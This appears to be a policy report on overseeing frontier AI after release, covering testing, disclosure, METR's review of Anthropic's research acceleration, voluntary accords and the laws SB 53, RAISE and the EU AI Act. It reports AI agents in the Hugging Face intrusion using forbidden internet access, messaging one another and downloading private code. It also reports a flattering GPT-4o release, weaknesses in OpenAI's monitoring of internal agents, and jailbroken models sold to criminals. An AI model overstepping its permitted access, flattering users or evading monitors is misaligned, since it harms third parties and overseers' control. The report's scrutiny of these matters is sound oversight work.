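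Attackers reportedly used Artex, the most prominent framework, to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. Compared with human attackers, the frameworks work faster, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also describes attackers delegating more of their work to machines.

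These attacks did not require a new frontier model. The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses and that their tools gave them no fundamentally new abilities. A model well below the US government's secret threshold could probably support such attacks, so a pre-release review limited to the most capable models would not cover it. Even a model that had passed a thorough review could help these attackers once someone built the right software around it.

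A developer may allow only known customers to use its strongest hacking features, but a reseller can pass that access on to strangers. The developer sees the reseller's account and the requests, but may not know who is making them. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets also sell jailbroken models, custom models and complete AI hacking services. Criminals who buy these don't need the skill to get past safeguards themselves.

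The NCSC's account of the defences is less alarming. The frameworks are easy to detect for now because they generate a lot of suspicious activity, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen. Most of the immediate benefit would therefore come from organisations fixing known flaws rather than from better tests of new models. That could change if later frameworks become harder to detect or if open models get much better at finding unknown flaws.

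### The value of a tested starting point

Pre-release tests catch common faults early, and they remain useful after a model changes because they give later testers a baseline. If a model deleted other people's files in 2% of test runs before release and in 10% after an update, the developer knows that something has gone wrong. Without the earlier figure, the developer might assume that 10% is normal.

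Developers also learn things from real use that no tester could learn in advance. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing only those where it knew enough about what the users had done. Together, their users had applied AI to all 14 stages of an attack in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods, from scouting a target to doing the final damage. After release, a developer can watch what hundreds of real criminals try and improve its filters accordingly, which a government tester posing as a criminal for a month cannot do.

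The study does not show how many attackers Anthropic missed. This kind of monitoring works only while people use a model through the developer, so it does nothing about downloaded models. It can limit resellers, because a developer can close their accounts when the requests look suspicious, even if it never identifies their customers.

For closed models, early tests, monitoring and quick repairs together probably prevent more harm than a month-long review of every update would. But this approach depends heavily on the developer's judgement. OpenAI's monitoring helped it withdraw a flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but the company had released that version despite its own testers' doubts.

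## Can outsiders check what companies promise and disclose?

The public knows that OpenAI's testers had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o because OpenAI admitted it afterwards. Much of what outsiders know about frontier models also comes from the companies that make them, and how well outsiders can check it depends on the claim.

### Testing the model, reading the records or waiting

Anyone with an account can check some claims by using the model. If a developer reports how often its model refuses requests for malicious software, researchers can send the model a thousand such requests and count the refusals. Their figure won't exactly match the developer's, because they don't have the developer's test questions, but they would notice a large difference.

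Outsiders can't check other claims without company records. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's filters handed requests over to an older model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A customer can find out which requests trigger the filters, but only Anthropic can count how often this happens across all its customers. Outsiders would also need OpenAI's records to check its statement that it spent 700,000 hours of computing on a search for jailbreaks.

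Claims about internal use are even harder to check, because outsiders may not know that the model exists. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that the company did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Outsiders can check whether a company met a deadline, but many safety promises depend on a condition instead of a date. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a set threshold. Each company chooses the threshold and measures the risk itself. If it releases a dangerous model, outsiders can't easily tell whether it broke the promise or sincerely judged the risk acceptable.

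### System cards, risk reports and safety frameworks

Developers make most of these claims in three kinds of document.

| Document | What it contains | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Tests of one model, its safeguards and its known limits | Outside testers check the parts they worked on; the developer writes the document |
| Risk report | The company's case for how dangerous its models are, including those it uses only internally | METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports |
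| Safety framework | Thresholds of danger, and what the company intends to do when a model reaches them | Often nobody outside the company |

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The table of contents of one Anthropic report lists monitoring of staff's use of Claude, the security of model weights and the model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down. It also lists an appendix that the company redacted entirely.

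In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also had a Claude model review the report, which took 24 minutes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the review called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. A company's own model is not an independent reviewer, and the review acknowledged this conflict of interest in its opening lines.

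In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz admitted that he had been wrong to be sceptical of such reports, because Anthropic was revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose. But his praise assumed that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it", and readers of the public version can't check that.

A reviewer with access to private material can check more. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, along with Anthropic's choice of redactions. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that a staff survey cited as evidence had too few participants, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, mostly because of evidence that had appeared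 since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests.

METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, but none of any other company's. The faults in Anthropic's reports are therefore unusually well documented, but this does not mean Anthropic is less careful than its competitors.

Safety frameworks get less scrutiny of this kind. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. By then, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

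### Did companies keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the most detailed study of the 2023 White House commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They gave each of the 16 signatories a point for an indicator only if the company itself had published sufficient evidence by the end of 2024.

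The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only in July 2024 and so had much less time to comply. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. With three indicators per company, that average is about 8 of 48 possible points, all earned by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

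These scores measure disclosure more than compliance. A company may protect its weights well but keep the details secret for good security reasons, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Some signatories also do little model development, so the promise about weights barely applied to them. But a company could also earn points by describing measures that no outsider had inspected. Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after making a commitment, companies should publish an account of what they have done. This would take little effort and at least give outsiders specific claims to check.

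The Seoul commitments also included a promise to publish a safety framework, which is much easier to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, including all three from China.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the 12 existing company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. The more serious problem was vague commitments, which often made it difficult to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. For example, a company that promises "appropriate" protection can defend almost any level of protection as appropriate.

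Scores were also generally low in two broader indices from December 2025. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers changed the questions and the list of companies, so the fall does not prove that individual companies became more secretive. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, no company scored above C+. Both indices depend heavily on what companies publish or tell the researchers.

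Some reports arrived late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card, and published one about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the first release had been "experimental". In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. Both companies relied on labels they had chosen themselves, though their explanations may have been sincere.

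### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a question outsiders could not answer from published documents. If models help build their successors, a company may produce new models faster than outsiders can learn to test them.

METR sent the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees to Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Someone who watched only public launches could not have known when an unreleased model began helping with research.

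The access had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models themselves. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

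Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
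| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes mainly from different assumptions about task difficulty, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The lower figure in the third row could mean that the benchmarks had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the pace on messier work could differ.

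METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of it. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these estimates little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result, which may be useless.

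Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's overall judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and said the details were confidential and could help its competitors speed up. METR kept control of its conclusions and the right to reveal where redactions mattered. It published a table of what it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

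Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a precise account of what speeds up AI research would be useful to any competitor. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Companies do not always redact so much. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and, apart from exceptions that METR noted, redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But that report was about misaligned agents, and its details were probably less useful to a competitor than Anthropic's research methods would be.

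METR also pointed out that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised their redactions. That risk gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient, even if it takes no money from them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the unredacted version. Officials could then check METR's judgement without giving the details to Anthropic's competitors, provided nobody leaked them.

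### The August risk report

METR could also compare the private and public versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to the public version, AI had sped up the company's work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

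Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to calculate the speed-up implied by one leading indicator, and got 1.97 times. That is strictly less than two, but a member of the public who read "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read the assessment, thought Anthropic had passed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

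On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in an amended share-offering document that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It is unclear whether METR's work prompted the statement. For almost three months before the statement, the public had only the more reassuring wording from August. A review under Executive Order 14409 would not have helped, because its benchmark measures hacking ability and Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2.

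Anthropic deserves some credit, since METR found the discrepancy in documents the company chose to share. If another developer's public and private estimates differ in the same way, outsiders may never find out.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who will explain what the records mean. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

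The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

It is unclear from the published accounts who is right. A developer has good reason to control what leaves the company, even when it goes to a trusted evaluator. METR had two security incidents in 2026, and in one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. OpenAI also did not stop all outside criticism. Two weeks after the announcement, METR published weaknesses that its tester and another from Redwood Research had found in OpenAI's monitoring of internal agents.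 Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified OpenAI's claim that it repaired the weaknesses affecting its live systems.

Even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may now say less to evaluators because they are unsure what is allowed. Clear rules on what staff may discuss and through which channels, agreed before an investigation starts, would protect both the employees and the company's secrets.

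### What government testers publish

A government tester could give the public a second account of a model, but CAISI has published little about American models since the administration told it in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments.

The public often learns CAISI's opinion of an American model only from the developer, as it did with Fable 5's safeguards. The 30-day review framework is also secret, so outsiders don't know which results officials are supposed to share.

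Testers have reasonable grounds for keeping some findings private. Developers may show more to testers who won't publish embarrassing results, and a detailed description of a jailbreak would help attackers. But testers can still publish a good deal. Two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra launched, for example, UK AISI published the model's success rates on Zero Energy, along with the costs and test conditions.

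### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

After the summer's break-ins, the administration asked the companies to check themselves more thoroughly. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is apparently the same agreement as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities mentioned earlier. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

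- **Internal controls** to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways
- **An internal team** to check that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal
- **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** to assess whether the controls are working
- **An independent committee of the board** to receive reports from the other three and make sure that the company deals with them

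The accord covers more of a model's life than a pre-release review does, because its controls are meant to start during training. It also addresses models' tendencies, such as breaking into systems without authorisation. If the companies had followed it earlier, an auditor might have noticed that OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring on the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, though its text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump,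 AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

In December, the companies in the accord agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors a month before anyone has settled the standards for judging those controls.

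Outsiders will be able to check easily whether companies meet the first deadline if each company names its auditor. Finding out whether the controls work will be much harder. The published accounts of the accord describe reports to the board but mention no duty to make those reports public. A company could also satisfy the wording with weak controls that work as intended.

### How a voluntary statement can gain legal force

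A false promise can be illegal even if no law required the company to make it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. If a developer falsely told hospitals that independent experts had tested its model's safeguards, the FTC could act even though the developer never had to commission a test.

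The FTC generally cannot fine a company the first time it breaks a promise of this kind. It can impose an order requiring the company to change its behaviour, then seek penalties if the company violates the order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier FTC privacy order. A voluntary statement can become binding this way, but the process often takes years.

The FTC can compel companies to produce records, a power that neither METR nor CAISI has, and it has begun to use this power on frontier developers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding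 AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC has not announced that either company broke the law.

Consumer law can't be used to enforce every promise an AI company makes. A promise to the White House about protecting model weights may not influence anyone's decision to buy a chatbot subscription, so breaking it might not count as deceiving customers. Vague promises are also hard to prove false.

Securities law protects investors. Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it has to file a registration statement that describes its business and risks. If the filing is false or misleading about something important, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic's statement that it had met its acceleration threshold was in a registration statement, so it carries more legal risk than the same words would in a blog post.

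The filing also helps protect Anthropic. Basu cites a Reuters report that the company's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who have read that warning would find it hard to claim later that they weren't told. However, US courts have sometimes found a warning misleading when it presented something that had already happened as only a possibility. A company therefore has reason to be careful about saying whether it has observed a rapid acceleration or only expects one.

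Under securities law, investors can recover only their own losses, so the law would do little for people outside the company who were harmed by a model if the harm didn't affect the share price. Liability also gives companies a reason to promise less. The precise commitments that Wang and colleagues recommend are the easiest to enforce, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to avoid them. The company can follow that advice where no law requires a disclosure.

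## Which legal duties continue after release?

A company can limit its liability for voluntary statements by promising less, but that doesn't remove duties that the law imposes. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act now impose such duties on developers of frontier models, and all three continue to apply after release. The state laws also cover some models that a company uses only internally. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI.

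### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. If its revenue was above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer", and most of the duties apply only to these companies.

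Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties for a large developer. It must publish a safety framework, publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, send the state summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, and report critical safety incidents.

The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risk, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of internal use. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says the law counts a single incident as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or if it damages property worth over $1 billion. The model must also have contributed to the incident in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight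 or evading its developer's control.

The company writes its own framework but then has to follow it, so breaking the kind of promise companies made in Seoul can now be illegal in California. A company can still write a vague framework that is hard to violate, and it can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The release report must summarise the company's risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require the company to use any. A "substantially modified" model needs a new report, but the company defines that term in its own framework. A company that considered an update minor, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, could probably release it without a new report.

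A large developer sends the California Office of Emergency Services summaries about its internal use of models every three months, unless it chooses another reasonable schedule. The office receives information about some models that the public may never hear of. The summaries are confidential, and the company decides what to put in them.

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and violations include materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. It gives officials no power to test a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on media reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions.

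Under SB 53, a company may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients, so it would not clearly protect the kind of communication at issue in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

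The original version of New York's RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The final version uses California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also defines a large developer by revenue, with the same $500 million test, according to the National Law Review.

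New York's and California's laws differ mainly in their deadlines for incident reports. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, a report must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of a model. If somebody else has modified the model, the developer may explain the limits of what it knows. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes this exception from the governor's memorandum. The exception will matter for open-weight models, because their developers often can't know what happened to a copy.

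New York also gives its Department of Financial Services broad authority to write rules and enforce the law, which a new office there will administer. The power to write rules could become the more important difference, because California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to close most gaps, while New York's regulators may be able to close some with a new rule. Fines under New York's law can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

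### The EU's rules and Code of Practice

The AI Act covers every general-purpose model that a company places on the EU market, but its main safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach.

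Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out detailed steps for meeting these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

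A signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks, normally before releasing it. It must then monitor the model in use and update the report if it has reason to believe the original case for safety no longer holds. For its most capable models, it generally updates the report at least every six months. These duties are the clearest legal response to test results going out of date.

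The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. If the incident continues, they send updates at least every four weeks.

The Commission's guidelines treat a model that its developer later changes as the same model, so the developer's duties continue even if it renames the model or releases it in stages. A customer that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

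The EU's rules are weakest on internal use. The Act's preamble excludes a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The code requires some assessment during development if the model is headed for release. But a research model that never leaves the company is probably outside the rules, unless regulators decide that its work is essential to the company's products.

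The EU has the strongest powers of inspection. The Commission can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to its source code. It can order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

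### The laws beside the 30-day review

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU rules and code | Voluntary 30-day review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; Commission can enforce from 2 August 2026 | Framework completed August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Same tests as California | Providers of general-purpose models; safety duties above 10^25 operations or by designation | Developers that agree, for models the government designates |
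| During training | Framework must cover the security of unreleased weights | Much as in California | Provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of knowing a model will cross the threshold | Developer may ask whether its model is covered |
| Internal use | Regular risk summaries to the state | Much as in California | Partly covered before release; purely internal models mostly are not | No known duty |
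| At release | Public report | Public report | Risk report to the AI Office | Up to 30 days of government access |
| Modified models | New report if the change is "substantial" | Much as in California | Developer's updates count as the same model; risk report updated | No published rule |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code | No known duty |
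| Power to inspect | None specific to AI models | Rulemaking, but no routine testing of models | Documents, model tests, source code | Whatever access the developer gives |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

None of the three laws requires a government to test a model before release, and such testing is all the American review adds. The laws also cover open-weight models above their thresholds, but the review reportedly exempts open-weight models.

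### Why the Hugging Face intrusion was not reportable in California

The break-ins of summer 2026 were the first serious test of SB 53. California concluded that OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The definition of a "critical safety incident" explains why. An incident qualifies if it fits one of four descriptions:

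- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

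The intrusion hurt nobody, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the fourth description comes close to fitting. OpenAI's agents used forbidden internet access and left one another messages, but that did not necessarily deceive OpenAI, and the state would also have had to find a greater risk of catastrophe.

A shorter deadline would have made no difference. OpenAI's security system raised its alert on 19 July, and the company disclosed its part two days later. If the deadlines had run from the alert, they would have fallen on 22 July in New York, 24 July under the EU code's rule for cybersecurity breaches and 3 August in California. OpenAI disclosed before all three dates, although California did not require it to report.

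Reporting deadlines also do little when a company is not looking for incidents. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident. Anthropic did not discover its January break-in until August, so even under a law that covered it, the report would have come seven months after the break-in.

Under the EU rules, whether OpenAI had to report may depend on what each model did. The internal research model was probably not covered, since OpenAI never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was publicly available from 9 July, so OpenAI would have had to report its part if regulators considered it serious enough.

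*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, wants it extended to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording would clearly have covered the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents downloaded private code. It would be less useful against a model that damaged a system without taking confidential information.

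State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but it is uncertain whether either would have stopped agents that OpenAI had failed to notice.

### Alleged breaches and the state's lawsuit

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with "High" hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, and that it had seen no sign GPT-5.3-Codex could do so.

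Both readings may be sincere. But a company's duty to follow its own rule is fairly weak if the company can settle a dispute by explaining what it meant. A regulator with the power to approve or reject the wording in advance could have prevented this dispute.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion in September and later served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued the company on 16 November. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) similarly describes the case as one about a lack of safeguards.

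The case is unlikely to depend on a missed incident report, because the state had already decided that the hack fell below the reporting threshold. The case shows that California can demand records and go to court after something has gone wrong, even though SB 53 gives it no right to inspect a model beforehand.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, is the most thorough study of SB 53 so far. It describes the law as a way out of a dilemma in which regulating AI too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. The law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence, which government can check. This should help lawmakers write better rules later.

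Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step but find its verification side underdeveloped. They conclude that California needs more capacity to evaluate models, must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They consider several basic choices still open, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

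The study is a guide to implementing the law, not an audit of companies' compliance. It discloses that some of its contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in its conclusions, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the incident reports. Its main criticism fits what happened with Hugging Face.

From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incident reports it receives, without naming companies. This will give outsiders slightly more information, but the first summary could be very short if the definition of a reportable incident stays as it is.

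Europe has had less time to test its powers. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models before 2 August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Hugging Face intrusion and most of the other known break-ins happened before the enforcement powers took effect.

### Are the computing thresholds still in the right place?

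All three laws use training computation to decide which models matter most. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a model can't lower it by underperforming on a test. Its weakness is that developers keep learning to make better models with less computation.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that put the American threshold in doubt. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, quotes him as adding that many used "considerably less" and relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes the later stages of training.

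SB 53's compute total also includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. Kaplan's figure can therefore be compared directly with the legal threshold, and most of the year's Claude models appear to be below it.

| Operations used in training | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | Not a frontier model | Basic duties only, unless the Commission designates the model |
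| 5 × 10^25 | Not a frontier model | Full safety duties |
| 2 × 10^26 | Frontier model | Full safety duties |

At least part of SB 53 still applies to Anthropic. The law covers any company that has trained or begun training at least one model above the threshold, and Anthropic has published a framework to comply with it. Kaplan wrote "most", so some models may be above the threshold. A commenter replying to the LessWrong post guesses that Mythos and Fable are probably among them.

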